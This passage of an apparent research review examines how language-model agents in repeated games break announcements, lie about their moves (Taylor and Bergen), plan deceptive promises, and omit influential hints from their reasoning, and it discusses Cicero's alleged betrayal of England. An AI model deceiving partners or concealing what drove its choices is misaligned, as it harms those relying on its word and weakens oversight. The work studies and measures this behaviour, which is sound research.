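The models in the one-shot study did not choose their announcements, so they could not have planned to mislead anyone with them. In the repeated games, the agents could choose to announce something they didn't intend to do. The studies also tested different models.

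The planning prompt probably also contributes to the premeditation, because it has separate questions about what the agent would do and what it would say. Running the same games with a prompt for the plan alone would show how much of the premeditation comes from those questions.

The measures are also applied to different texts. Suppose an agent plans to order the expensive dish but announces the cheap one. When it makes its final choice, it writes only that the expensive dish has the higher payoff whatever the others do. Its broken announcement would count as premeditated, but its final reasoning would get an awareness score of 1, so the same decision would support both findings.

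### Misleading messages sent after the action

Researchers can also look for deceit without reading a model's reasoning, by varying whether a false message could benefit the sender. Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?*, did this with eight models, none newer than Llama 3.1. The prompts did not mention deception, except in one condition that discouraged lying.

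The main game was Matching Pennies, in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. The model first chose A or B, then wrote a free-form message to the other player, who chose last. Since the model had already chosen when it wrote the message, a change of mind could not explain a difference between its message and its choice. Taylor and Bergen counted a message as deceptive if it stated the opposite of the model's actual choice.

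Each model played 144 times in each condition. The table gives the share of games with a deceptive message.

| Condition | All eight models | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching Pennies | 19% | 16% | 49% |
| Stag Hunt | 15% | 13% | 42% |
| All payoffs are zero | 6% | 1% | 22% |
| Matching Pennies, other player has already chosen | 4% | 0% | 17% |
| Matching Pennies, with a reminder that lying is wrong | 9% | 0% | 40% |

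The models misstated their choice much more often when the message could still influence the other player (19%) than when that player had already chosen (4%). This is the best evidence of deceit here, because carelessness about matching words to actions should have produced similar rates in both cases. The remaining 4% may be closer to the rate of plain error, at least for most of the models.

The mismatches in the Stag Hunt also went mostly one way. In 164 games, a model said it had chosen or would choose A, the cooperative action, but chose B. The reverse happened only 8 times. Random slips would be more evenly divided, but a model that often chooses B and tends to sound cooperative could produce this pattern without any strategy.

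Taylor and Bergen also suggest that models that reason better deceive more selectively, but the evidence is weak. It consists of three correlations with the mathematics scores of seven models, and only one was statistically significant. The reminder that lying is wrong had a clear effect on some models. It eliminated deceptive messages from GPT-4 Turbo, but Llama 3 70B still sent 58, compared with 71 without the reminder.

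### Whether a written plan reveals an intention

The premeditation rate is based on the agent's plan as evidence of its intention, but the plan is also text that the model wrote in response to a prompt. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this and call their measure self-reported premeditation.

A model's stated reasoning can leave out something that affected its decision. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 study by Anthropic researchers, models answered questions that came with hints. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%.

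Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, tested whether better decisions come with better explanations. They used a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The dominant action is to bid what the item is worth to you. Suppose it's worth 30. If the highest rival bid is 20, you win and pay 20 whether you bid 30 or 40. If the highest rival bid is 35, bidding 40 wins you the item, but you pay 35 and lose 5.

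Each model wrote a plan, usually about 70 words long, before it bid. The researchers varied how the prompt presented the decision. Laying out the possible outcomes roughly halved the distance between the models' bids and the right ones. Adding a sentence explaining that a bid determines whether you win, but not the price you pay, also improved the bids. The plans did not show a correspondingly better understanding of the auction after either change.

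When the prompt in one auction asked the models to think about the worst case for each bid, their plans changed but their bids did not detectably improve. In another version of the auction, the price rose step by step and the models decided at each step whether to stay in. Models that stated the correct rule, to stay while the price is below the item's value, followed it no better than models that didn't state it.

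These results come from older, weaker models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Zhu and colleagues chose because they still made enough mistakes to study. The results also concern the reasons given in a plan more than the action it names. A plan to bid 30 because "higher bids are risky" may predict the bid accurately but explain it poorly.

An announcement can predict an action without causing it. In the dinner game, the private plan matched the final order in more than 99% of decisions for all three models, but this doesn't show that the reasons in the plan caused the order. The final prompt also showed the agent its own plan, which could have made the agent more likely to carry it out. Researchers could test this by replacing the plan in the prompt with a plan to order the other dish. If the agent then ordered that dish, the written plan would be affecting the choice, rather than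 just reporting an intention the agent already had.

### Testing for forgetting

The two game studies provide little evidence about forgetting, because their prompts repeated the announcement when the agent had to act. In longer tasks, an agent may have to remember a promise through many unrelated messages and then recognise when to act on it. Psychologists call this ability prospective memory. Llama 3.1 8B seems to have failed at this in the office-chat experiment, where it dropped promises that nobody had cancelled.

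A simple experiment could separate forgetting from disregard. An agent makes a promise, works on something else and then reaches the point where it should act. In half of the runs, the harness shows it the promise again just before that point. If the agent keeps the promise only when reminded, it probably forgot it in the other runs. Better memory won't help an agent that breaks the promise despite the reminder.

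In some runs, the researcher could instead ask the agent to list its open promises. An agent that lists the promise correctly but doesn't act on it unprompted still has the information but fails to recognise when to use it. A reminder tied to the event, such as "the agenda is now final", would help it more than a longer memory.

### Cicero and the promises it could revise

The hardest case to classify is Cicero, a Diplomacy-playing system that Meta's researchers presented in 2022. In this board game, seven players negotiate in private, then write down their moves and reveal them simultaneously, and nothing enforces the promises they make. Cicero played 40 online games against people and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game.

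Cicero had a planning program that chose moves and a language model that wrote messages based on the current plan. Meta's researchers described it as largely honest and said that it never intentionally betrayed an ally, because its messages matched what it planned to do when it sent them. It could still revise the plan as negotiations went on, so on this account its broken promises were changes of mind.

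Park, Goldstein and colleagues rejected this account in *AI Deception* (2024), a survey of deceptive behaviour by AI systems. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea against England. It then told England that it would help defend the North Sea, and afterwards told Germany that England believed this. Park and colleagues argue that a change of mind can't explain these messages, because Cicero had arranged the attack before it reassured England.

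This is a strong objection, though the messages alone don't show what the planner was doing. It might have dropped the attack before the message to England and returned to it later. Cicero's stored plans from the time of each message would show whether it did. Even then, a promise to defend England if somebody attacks isn't a planned move, so matching messages to moves may not have been enough to keep that promise honest.

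Even if Meta's account is entirely correct, a problem remains. A system can mean every message when it sends it and still be unreliable if it revises its plans freely and gives no weight to what it has already told others. England would lose the same territory whether Cicero lied or changed its mind. Honest messages about current plans would have protected England only if Cicero had also warned it when the plan changed, and a player about to attack has a strong reason not to give that warning.

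## How to measure whether a promise changed the listener's action

A promise may have no influence even if the speaker keeps it, because the listener might have acted the same way without it. A break rate doesn't measure influence, since it compares a speaker's words only with that speaker's own actions. To measure influence, a researcher has to compare what the listener does after the promise with what it does after a different message in the same situation.

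Responsiveness measures this difference. It is the probability that the listener cooperates after a promise to cooperate, minus the probability that it cooperates after an announcement of defection:

$$R = P(\text{cooperate} \mid \text{do}(\text{promise to cooperate}), h) - P(\text{cooperate} \mid \text{do}(\text{announcement of defection}), h).$$

Here $h$ is the history of play. The history and the payoffs are the same in both terms. The "do" means that the experimenter chose the message. If a listener cooperates 80% of the time after the promise and 30% of the time after the announcement of defection, its responsiveness is 0.5.

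The experimenter has to choose the message because a speaker's own choice depends on the earlier rounds. After several friendly rounds, a speaker is more likely to promise cooperation, and a listener is more likely to cooperate even if it ignores every message. Cooperation would then be more common after promises, but the friendly rounds would be the cause.

A listener can also believe an announcement completely and still have a responsiveness of zero. The table shows the payoffs in four games that Lorè and colleagues used, where A is the cooperative action. The last column gives the responsiveness of a listener that believes every announcement and cares only about its own payoff.

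| Game | Both A | B against A | A against B | Both B | Responsiveness of a selfish believer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Snowdrift | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Stag Hunt | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmony | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

In Snowdrift, two drivers are stuck behind a bank of snow. Each would rather let the other shovel, but would shovel alone rather than stay stuck. A driver who believes that the other will shovel therefore stays in the car, which makes responsiveness negative. The Prisoner's Dilemma and Harmony each have a dominant action, so zero responsiveness in those games doesn't show whether the listener believed the promise. Testing belief requires a game like the Stag Hunt or Snowdrift.

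### Agreement without influence

Compliance is the agreement between one agent's action and another agent's announcement, whatever caused the agreement. It is easier to measure than responsiveness because it requires no intervention. Shi and colleagues calculated it in their repeated games, including dinner games that mixed GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 agents.

In the groups with one Claude agent and four GPT agents, everyone ordered the expensive dish in every round. In the first round, about 90% of the announcements were for the cheap dish, so only about 10% matched the orders. By the fourth round, everyone announced the expensive dish, so compliance reached 100%. The agents' trust in one another rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 on the five-point scale, but their orders and payoffs did not change. Shi and colleagues rightly describe this as better calibration of announcements rather than cooperation.

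Compliance can't be used as a measure of responsiveness. To see why, suppose that four diners each listen to a speaker who always announces the expensive dish.

| Listener | Orders cheap after "cheap" | Orders cheap after "expensive" | Responsiveness | Compliance with this speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always orders expensive | Never | Never | 0 | 100% |
| Copies the announcement | Always | Never | 1 | 100% |
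| Always orders cheap | Always | Always | 0 | 0% |
| Does the opposite | Never | Always | −1 | 0% |

This speaker never announces the cheap dish, so more data from these dinners would not distinguish the diner who copies from the one who always orders the expensive dish. The same problem applies to the groups of Llama agents described earlier, which announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one. They may have ordered the cheap dish regardless of what they heard, or because they expected the others to do the opposite of what they announced.

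Llama may adjust its orders to other agents' announcements, as Shi and colleagues suggest, but showing this would require comparing its orders under each of the two announcements with the same history. Their one-shot study covered every combination of announcements, so its answers could be used to calculate responsiveness this way.

### Informative messages that nobody uses

The distinction between informing and influencing comes from older research on learned communication, in which small neural networks start with meaningless symbols and learn by trial and error how to use them. Many researchers took a higher reward, or a clear link between symbols and situations, as a sign that the networks were communicating.

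*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe et al., 2019) distinguishes two conditions for communication. *Positive signalling* means that an agent's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. *Positive listening* means that a message changes how another agent behaves. An agent that always truthfully announces its next action shows positive signalling, even if no other agent acts on the announcement.

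To measure listening, Lowe and colleagues proposed the *causal influence of communication*. The researcher freezes the game just before the listener acts, substitutes each possible message in turn and records how the listener's action probabilities change. The size of the change is the mutual information between message and action:

$$I = \sum_m p(m) \sum_a p(a \mid m) \log_2 \frac{p(a \mid m)}{p(a)},$$

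where $p(m)$ is the probability that the speaker sends message $m$, $p(a \mid m)$ is the probability that the listener then takes action $a$, and $p(a)$ is the average of this probability over all messages.

Suppose a speaker sends a promise or a threat with equal probability, and the listener cooperates 90% of the time after the promise and 30% after the threat. The causal influence is about 0.30 bits, out of a possible 1 bit. If the listener ignored the message, the influence would be zero.

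Unlike causal influence, responsiveness shows which message led to more cooperation. If the listener cooperated 30% of the time after the promise and 90% after the threat, causal influence would be the same, but responsiveness would be −0.6 instead of 0.6. Causal influence also depends on how often the speaker sends each message. If the speaker made the promise 99% of the time, causal influence would fall almost to zero, even though the listener would react to each message as before.

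In their main experiment, Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of networks on games whose payoffs changed at random every round. Both networks received all the payoffs and exchanged symbols before they acted. The symbols appeared to signal the sender's next action. In the smallest games, with two actions and four symbols, the mutual information between a network's symbol and its own next action reached 0.19, compared with 0.001 for random symbols.

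But changing the symbol had almost no effect on the listener in 89.3% of these games. With four actions the share was 97.9%, and with eight it was 99.9%. ("Almost no effect" means that the measure was within 2% of its minimum. The minimum in the paper is the logarithm of the number of symbols rather than zero, but this doesn't affect the comparison.)

The researchers then trained new pairs and replaced every symbol with a random one before it reached the listener. The senders' original symbols could no longer influence the listeners, but they still predicted the senders' actions just as well as before. This happened because each network chose its symbol and its action from the same internal features, which incidentally correlated the two. When the researchers used separate networks for symbols and actions, the correlation nearly vanished. The listeners could gain little from the symbols anyway,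 because the payoffs alone predicted the other player's action almost as accurately.

A language model also uses the same network to write its messages and choose its actions, but its words already have meanings, so the accident Lowe and colleagues found won't necessarily recur in the same form. Still, a model's messages may predict its actions well without affecting other agents. For example, the programming agent described earlier ignored its partner's exact account of where new code would go.

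A later survey, *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), draws the same distinction, noting that informative signals don't guarantee communication because the receiver may ignore them. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls positive listening a "relatively weak demand". A message that raised the chance of cooperation from 50% to 50.1% would be enough to meet the original definition, so the size of the change matters more than whether there was one.

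Lowe and colleagues also warn about averaging responsiveness over different games, and this warning applies to language models. A selfish believer has a responsiveness of 1 in the Stag Hunt and −1 in Snowdrift, so its average over the two would be zero even though every message changed its action.

The other warning is that a network trained with messages may perform worse without them just because the input is unfamiliar, even if the messages contained nothing useful. Lowe and colleagues therefore recommend training separate networks with and without a channel. Few researchers can train a large language model twice, so most have to find a suitable replacement for the message instead.

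### Less switching in four repeated games

Lorè and colleagues ran the most detailed of these tests on language models. They used four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and the four games in the first table. Each game came in six versions, one with neutral wording and five with a story about business, environmental policy, friendship, teamwork or international relations. For every combination of model, game and version, 100 pairs of agents played ten rounds with messages and another 100 played without, for a total of 19,200 pairs.

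The researchers measured how steady each agent's behaviour was using adjacent-round switching, the share of rounds after the first in which an agent changed its action. An agent that plays A, A, B, B, B has one switch in four opportunities, or 25%. Messages reduced average switching from 63.8% to 18.9%, but the effect differed greatly between models. The figures below are averages over the four games.

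| Model | Switching without messages | Switching with messages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94.4% | 11.3% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 91.7% | 18.2% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 37.0% | 28.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32.0% | 17.5% |

An agent that chose at random each round, with fixed probabilities, would switch at most half the time on average. The much higher rates for Qwen and Granite show that these models were alternating systematically. Of the Qwen agents without messages, 91.5% switched at every opportunity. In Harmony, most of the perfectly alternating pairs switched together, from both playing A to both playing B and back, so they weren't taking turns.

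Lorè and colleagues note that a tendency to avoid repeating the last answer would explain this pattern, but they didn't test it. If that is the cause, almost any text between answers might interrupt the habit. The large average reduction therefore mainly reflects the unusual way two models play.

Messages significantly reduced switching in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and story, and increased it in five. All five increases occurred with Falcon or Gemma in the friendship or teamwork stories.

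An agent that defects in all ten rounds never switches, so less switching doesn't necessarily mean more cooperation. In this experiment, the two did occur together. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, messages raised the share of cooperative actions from 58.6% to 82.1% and the average payoff per round from 2.34 to 2.74. But Falcon played A in about 86% of Stag Hunt rounds with or without messages.

An earlier paper from the same group, *Communication Enhances LLMs’ Stability in Strategic Thinking*, covered only the Prisoner's Dilemma and measured how smoothly the agents' average cooperation changed over time. But if half the agents play A, B, A, B and the other half play B, A, B, A, the average stays at 50% while every agent switches in every round. Counting each agent's switches detects these changes.

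Neither experiment measured responses to promises. Lorè and colleagues told the agents not to reveal their chosen action in their messages, so the agents were supposed to send general appeals rather than statements like "I will play A". Besides receiving a message, each agent in the version with messages got longer instructions, including a warning that messages might not be truthful, and wrote its own message before acting. Any of these differences could have made the agents steadier.

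### Replacing only the current message

To isolate the effect of the latest message, the researchers replayed decisions from games in which the agents had talked. They took 20 pairs from each combination of model, game and story, which gave 38,400 decisions. For each decision, they kept the instructions and everything from earlier rounds, and changed only the message block just before the agent's choice. They recorded the probability the model assigned to A instead of sampling one action.

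From these probabilities, they calculated expected switching. If an agent plays A with probability $p$ in one round and $q$ in the next, the chance that its two actions differ is

$$E = p(1-q) + (1-p)q = \underbrace{(p-q)^2}_{\text{drift}} + \underbrace{p(1-p) + q(1-q)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

An agent whose probability of playing A falls from 0.9 to 0.7 between rounds has an expected switching of $0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.7 = 0.34$. Drift, the change in the agent's preference between rounds, contributes $0.2^2 = 0.04$. Uncertainty within the two rounds contributes $0.09 + 0.21 = 0.30$, which is most of the total. An agent that was certain of A in one round and certain of B in the next would have an expected switching of 1, all of it from drift.

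The table shows how much each kind of text reduced expected switching compared with no current message. Negative numbers mean switching increased. The unrelated text was "The sky is blue. Grass is green. Seven is odd. Squares have four sides."

| Text before the choice | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's real message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Agent's own message, shown as the partner's | 13.1 | 5.4 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
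| Partner's message, shown as the agent's own | 4.4 | 1.3 | −0.5 | −2.1 |
| Agent's own message, shown as its own | 4.7 | 1.6 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Unrelated text, not shown as a message | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| Unrelated text, shown as the partner's message | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |

(All figures are percentage points.)

Four unrelated sentences about the sky and squares reduced Qwen's expected switching by more than half as much as a real message did, and Falcon's by slightly more than a real message did. Some of the apparent effect of communication therefore comes from the presence of text rather than its content, so comparing messages only with silence would overstate the effect of what the agents said.

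The message's content still mattered, at least for Qwen. Unrelated text had a 7.4-point effect, with 6.4 points from lower uncertainty within each round and only 1.0 from less drift in the model's preference between rounds. The partner's real message reduced uncertainty by 8.7 points and drift by 4.2.

The label also mattered, because unrelated text made every model less steady when the prompt presented it as the partner's message. The benefit measured for Qwen from a real message therefore depends heavily on the comparison. It is about 5.5 points compared with unlabelled unrelated text, 12.9 compared with no message, and 21.1 compared with unrelated text labelled as the partner's message.

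The last of these comparisons is the best test of content because it holds the label fixed. But it is strange for a partner to reply with facts about squares, and the model may be reacting to that strangeness. A polite but irrelevant sentence, such as "I hope your day is going well", would be a fairer control.

Qwen acted almost the same whether the text under its partner's name was the partner's message or Qwen's own. The two agents had the same instructions, so their messages may often have been similar. But this comparison shows no sign that Qwen used information specific to its partner, as it would need to do to respond to a promise.

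The replay also removed only the latest message, so an effect that had built up over earlier rounds would still be present in the "no message" version. This limitation is most visible in Granite. Messages reduced its switching by 73.5 points in the full games, yet removing the latest message changed almost nothing. Lorè and colleagues suggest that Granite's steadiness may come from the accumulated history or from the messages it wrote itself. The instructions also still described a messaging phase, so a missing message may have been an unusual input for the model, much as Lowe and colleagues warned.

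### The same words after different actions

In a second replay, the researchers wrote two messages themselves, one friendly ("I intend to pursue the mutually beneficial outcome this round") and one selfish ("I intend to prioritize my own highest possible score this round"). They combined each message with a previous round in which the listener had always played A and the partner had played either A or B.

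The table shows how much higher expected switching was after the selfish message than after the friendly one, in percentage points.

| Model | Partner had just played A | Partner had just played B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 3.2 | −3.6 |
| Falcon | 39.8 | −0.8 |
| Gemma | 11.9 | −24.3 |
| Granite | 19.9 | −12.7 |

The effect of a message depended on the history. After the partner had played A, the selfish message made all four models less steady than the friendly one did. After the partner had played B, the selfish message made them steadier, though hardly at all in Falcon. Averaging over the two histories would give Granite a difference of only 3.6 points and hide two much larger effects in opposite directions. A natural explanation is that the models were more decided when the partner's message matched its last action.

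This replay comes close to a test of responsiveness, since it varies the announced intention and controls the partner's last action. But Lorè and colleagues analysed expected switching, which can miss even a very strong response. Suppose a listener plays A with probability 0.9 in every round after the friendly message and 0.1 in every round after the selfish one. Its responsiveness is 0.8, but its expected switching is $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18$ after either message. The researchers recorded the probability of A for every combination, so they could calculate responsiveness directly from the same data.

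### Removing a direction inside the model

Both replays keep the earlier history fixed, so they can't show how a different action would affect the rest of the game. In a third experiment, using Qwen and Falcon, agents played new Prisoner's Dilemma games after a change inside the model.

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, or vector. The experiment had three steps:

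1. The researchers recorded the vectors just before the model chose an action, after friendly and after selfish messages. Each set contained equally many cases in which the partner had last played A and B.
2. They subtracted the average vector for selfish messages from the average for friendly ones. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction $d$ along which the two kinds of message differ.
3. Whenever the model chose an action in a new game, they removed the part of its vector $h$ that lay along this direction, leaving $h' = h - (h \cdot d)d$. They didn't interfere when the model wrote messages.

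The experiment tested every second layer of the two 28-layer models and compared each altered game with an unaltered game that had the same story and random seed. Up to layer 18, removing the direction didn't significantly increase switching. At layer 22, removing it raised Qwen's switching from 6% to 70%. In Falcon, the largest increase was 58 percentage points, at layer 20.

Within each round, the altered Qwen agents were on average about as decided as an agent that picks one action with 97% probability, so they weren't choosing at random. But the action they favored kept changing from round to round. Removing the direction brought back confident alternation much like that in the games without messages.

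This shows that steady play depended on something in these layers, but not that it depended on the meaning of the message. The friendly and selfish messages favour different actions, so the direction may partly represent a preference for A over B. Removing that preference could disrupt play regardless of how the model had formed it. The researchers also didn't remove random directions for comparison, so they can't rule out a similar effect from other changes of this kind.

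All these results come from games of ten rounds, played by small models that don't reason at length before answering. Option A always appeared before option B, and the researchers didn't swap the labels and repeat the games in which models alternated most. Larger models may not alternate even without messages, in which case messages would have much less switching to reduce.

### A test for responses to promises

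A sound test can combine the best parts of these designs. The version below uses the two-player Stag Hunt from the first table, because in that game a listener should act differently after "I will play A" than after "I will play B" if it believes its partner.

1. **Write the partner's record.** Each listener reads about eight earlier rounds with the same actions and payoffs. Only the partner's announcements differ. They match its actions in all eight rounds, in four of them or in none. In every version, the partner announced A four times and played A four times, so a reliable partner doesn't also look more cooperative.
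2. **Randomise the current message.** The partner promises A, announces B, sends a polite but irrelevant sentence or sends nothing. The three messages have about the same length.
3. **Swap the sender.** In some runs, the same sentence comes from an agent that isn't playing this round. A listener that reacts to it just as strongly has reacted to the words, not to its partner's promise.
4. **Swap the labels.** In half the runs, A and B change places, as does the order in which the prompt lists them.
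5. **Record the listener's choice** and calculate responsiveness separately for each record and sender.
6. **Let the game continue.** The listener's actual choice enters the history, and both agents play several more rounds.

The irrelevant sentence shows how much of an effect comes from receiving any text, whatever it says. In an invented example, a listener cooperates in 40% of runs after silence, 60% after the irrelevant sentence, 70% after a promise of A and 55% after an announcement of B. Cooperation is 30 points higher after the promise than after silence, but the irrelevant sentence alone raises it by 20 points. The listener's responsiveness, the difference between its cooperation rates after the promise of A and the announcement of B, is only 0.15.

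Comparing a listener's responsiveness across partners with different records shows whether it takes reliability into account. If a selfish listener relies on the record, its responsiveness should be 1 with the partner that always kept its word and −1 with the one that never did. The partner that kept its word half the time has a one-half chance of playing A after either announcement. That is above the one-third threshold derived earlier, so the listener should play A whichever announcement it hears, for a responsiveness of 0. A listener whose responsiveness is equally high with all three partners is taking announcements at face value.

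A researcher needs about 390 independent runs for each of the two messages to have an 80% chance of detecting a moderate effect, such as a difference between cooperation rates of 45% and 55%. Reading the model's action probabilities directly, as Lorè and colleagues did, can reduce this number, but not every provider makes them available.

The researcher must also decide what the listener knows about the test. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, distinguish interventions that an agent knows about when it chooses its strategy from those it doesn't. If the listener knows that the experimenter picks messages at random, it has good reason to ignore them. A responsiveness of zero would then be weak evidence of how the listener treats real promises.

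If only the listener's prompt contains the replacement message, the two agents will have different records of the conversation. That is acceptable for measuring the listener's first choice, but it could cause confusion in continued games. For example, the listener might accuse the speaker of breaking a promise that the speaker has no record of making. For the later rounds, the harness should put the replacement in both prompts. The result then measures the promise's effect on the pair rather than on the listener alone, since the promise may also influence the speaker who supposedly made it.

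## When it pays to act on another agent's promise

A listener can respond too strongly to promises as well as too weakly. In the one-shot fishing game, Shi and colleagues told Qwen3-30B what the other players had announced, and the model reasoned that "the other agents have already caught 8 fish", although nobody had caught anything yet. It treated the announcements as facts without any evidence that the speakers were reliable.

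A well-calibrated listener trusts a promise only as far as the speaker is reliable. How reliable the speaker must be for the promise to be worth acting on depends on what the listener gains if the speaker keeps it and loses if the speaker breaks it.

### The one-third threshold

In the two-player Stag Hunt described earlier, A is the better choice when the other player's chance of playing A is above one third. If the other player promises to play A and keeps that promise with probability $q$, the expected payoff is $5q$ from playing A and $1 + 2q$ from playing B, so acting on the promise is better when $q > \tfrac{1}{3}$.

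At $q = 0.6$, playing A yields 3.0 and playing B yields 2.2. At $q = 0.2$, A yields 1.0 and B yields 1.4.

Other decisions have different thresholds. If a listener gains $G$ by acting on a kept promise and loses $L$ by acting on a broken one, it should act when the probability $q$ that the promise is kept satisfies $q > L/(G+L)$. In the Stag Hunt, $G = 2$ and $L = 1$, so the threshold is $1/3$. Now suppose an agent is deciding whether to delete some files that its partner has promised to back up. If deleting them saves a minute when the partner keeps its word and loses 99 minutes of work when it doesn't, the agent should delete them only if the partner is more than 99% reliable.

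The speaker's overall break rate can be a misleading guide to $q$. Suppose a speaker has announced A and B ten times each, and followed through on all its announcements of B but only two of A. It has kept its word 60% of the time, but $q$ for a promise to play A is only 0.2, so the listener should play B when it hears that promise.

A promise can also be worth following when most of the speakers who make it are lying. Suppose two of eight speakers plan to play A and say so. The other six plan to play B, but three of them also say they will play A. Two of the five promises are genuine, so $q = 0.4$, which is above the threshold. Without messages, the chance that a speaker plays A would be one in four, so the listener should play B.

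### What repetition changes

In a single round of the Diner's Dilemma, a listener that cares only about its own payoff has no reason to order the cheap dish at any value of $q$, because doing so always lowers its payoff by 3.8 points.

Repetition can make it worthwhile, because today's order may affect what the others order later. Suppose all five diners promise to order cheap until somebody orders expensive, and to order expensive from then on. A listener believes with probability $q$ that the other four mean it, and that otherwise they will always order expensive. Ordering cheap in the first round costs the listener 3.8 either way. If the promises are genuine, it also keeps everyone's payoff at 3 rather than 2 in each later round. With $N$ further rounds expected, ordering cheap therefore pays when

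$$qN > 3.8.$$

If there is always a 90% chance of another round, $N$ is 9 and the threshold for $q$ is about 0.42. If $N$ is below 3.8, even a promise that is sure to be kept isn't worth acting on.

This argument depends on the diners not knowing which round is the last. If they know, each does best to order the expensive meal in that round, whatever happened before. That leaves no future cooperation to protect in the second-to-last round, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The prompts in *When Agents Lie* didn't give the number of rounds, and the first-round prompts didn't mention that the game would repeat.

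### One Llama agent among Claude or GPT agents

In that study, Shi and colleagues also mixed models within a group, using the same sequence of private plan, public announcement and final action. The most striking results come from dinner games in which the group included only one Llama 4 Maverick agent.

| The other four agents | Llama speaks | Llama's payoff per round | Others' payoff | Announcements the others broke | Rounds in which Llama ordered cheap |
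|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | First | 0.02 | 2.62 | 14% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Last | −0.10 | 2.67 | 26% | 56% |
| GPT-5.2 | First | 0.82 | 2.37 | 79% | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | Last | 0.23 | 2.68 | 88% | 58% |

The last column is an estimate from the payoffs. Everyone at a table pays the same share of the bill, so two diners' payoffs differ only by the 5 points of extra joy from the expensive dish. A gap of 2.60 therefore means Llama ordered the cheap dish 52 percentage points more often than the Claude agents, whose payoffs imply they almost never ordered it.

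The gap was present in all ten rounds. An agent that always ordered expensive would have earned at least 2 points per round, so Llama would have done better by ignoring every message.

Speaking last didn't help Llama either, and among GPT agents it made the gap larger. Shi and colleagues suggest that an agent that trusts announcements is exploited more when it has more information. But every agent saw all the announcements before choosing its dish, so speaking last only let Llama read the other messages before writing its own. Perhaps this led Llama to promise the cheap dish more often and then keep its word, but the published averages can't show whether it did.

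The outsider also earned more than the others when most of the group ran on Llama. A Claude agent that spoke first among four Llama agents earned 5.99 per round, compared with their 1.95. GPT-5.2 didn't simply defect against everyone. In the same position, it earned 4.15, compared with the Llama agents' 2.60, and the payoffs imply that it ordered cheap in about two thirds of rounds. When it spoke last, it earned 6.31 and almost never ordered cheap.

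In one contrary result, Llama reportedly earned 2.85 points more than GPT in a group of two Llama agents and three GPT agents. This may be a labelling error. In the same set of results, two Llama agents among three Claude agents earned 6.95 each in El Farol, although a single Llama agent in such a group made a small loss. The 6.95 is close to what Claude agents typically earned as the minority among Llama agents, which was about 7.

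### Where the gap was small

The table shows how much more or less a single Llama agent earned than the other four agents. Each cell gives the gap when Llama spoke first, followed by the gap when it spoke last.

| Game | Among GPT agents | Among Claude agents |
|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | −1.55, −2.45 | −2.60, −2.77 |
| Tragedy of the Commons | −0.11, −0.50 | −0.67, −0.67 |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | −0.53, −0.60 | −0.62, −0.49 |
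| Public Goods | −0.23, −0.18 | −0.36, −0.08 |
| Weakest Link | −0.38, −0.27 | +0.16, +0.09 |
| El Farol Bar | +1.71, +0.34 | +1.22, +0.98 |

The gap was consistently small in Weakest Link, where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort and nobody gains by making less effort than the rest. It was also modest in Public Goods, at most 0.45 points for any mix of models. Shi and colleagues report gaps below 0.40 in the Volunteer's Dilemma and El Farol, but their full results include larger ones.

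The largest gap was in El Farol, where a Claude agent speaking last among four Llama agents earned 8.51 points more than they did. The Llama agents nearly always stayed home, which earned them nothing, and the Claude agent had the bar almost to itself. They would have earned no more if it had stayed home too, so this wasn't exploitation in the same sense as in the dinner game, where each expensive order lowers everyone else's score by 1.2 points.

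### Truthful defection and high trust

Groups of Claude and GPT agents had no payoff gap in the dinner game, because everyone ordered the expensive dish. Their trust in one another rose as they began to announce truthfully that they would order it. The detailed results cast doubt on the claim that one Claude agent and four GPT agents were fully truthful from the fourth round on. If they had been, they could have broken their announcements only in the first three of the ten rounds, or at most 30% of the time, but the Claude agent broke 44% and the GPT agents 66%.

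The pattern is clearer with one GPT agent among four Claude agents. When the GPT agent spoke first, it broke 21% of its announcements and the Claude agents broke 10%. The Claude agents' average trust in it rose from 2.76 in the first five rounds to 4.06 in the last five. Every agent still earned 2.00 per round, a third less than it would have earned if all had ordered cheap.

The trust scale helps explain how this can happen. A score of 5 meant an agent "reliably follows through", which is true of a diner who announces the expensive dish and orders it. A score of 1 meant an agent would "definitely defect/lie". An honest defector fits both descriptions, and the agents seem to have based their ratings mainly on honesty.

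The all-Llama groups showed the opposite combination, with very low trust and nearly the best shared payoff. A high trust score therefore meant that an agent's announcements predicted its actions well, even if those actions left the group worse off. Asking separately how likely an agent is to keep its word and to order the cheap dish would avoid this confusion.

### Do the models have different conventions?

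Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treats an announcement as a commitment that others can coordinate on, while Claude and GPT treat it as cheap talk. On this reading, Llama loses because it orders the cheap option in response to promises that the others don't intend to keep.

Since ordering the expensive option always earns more points, belief in the promises isn't enough to explain Llama's orders. Llama must also be willing to give up points in return for the cooperation it expects from the others.

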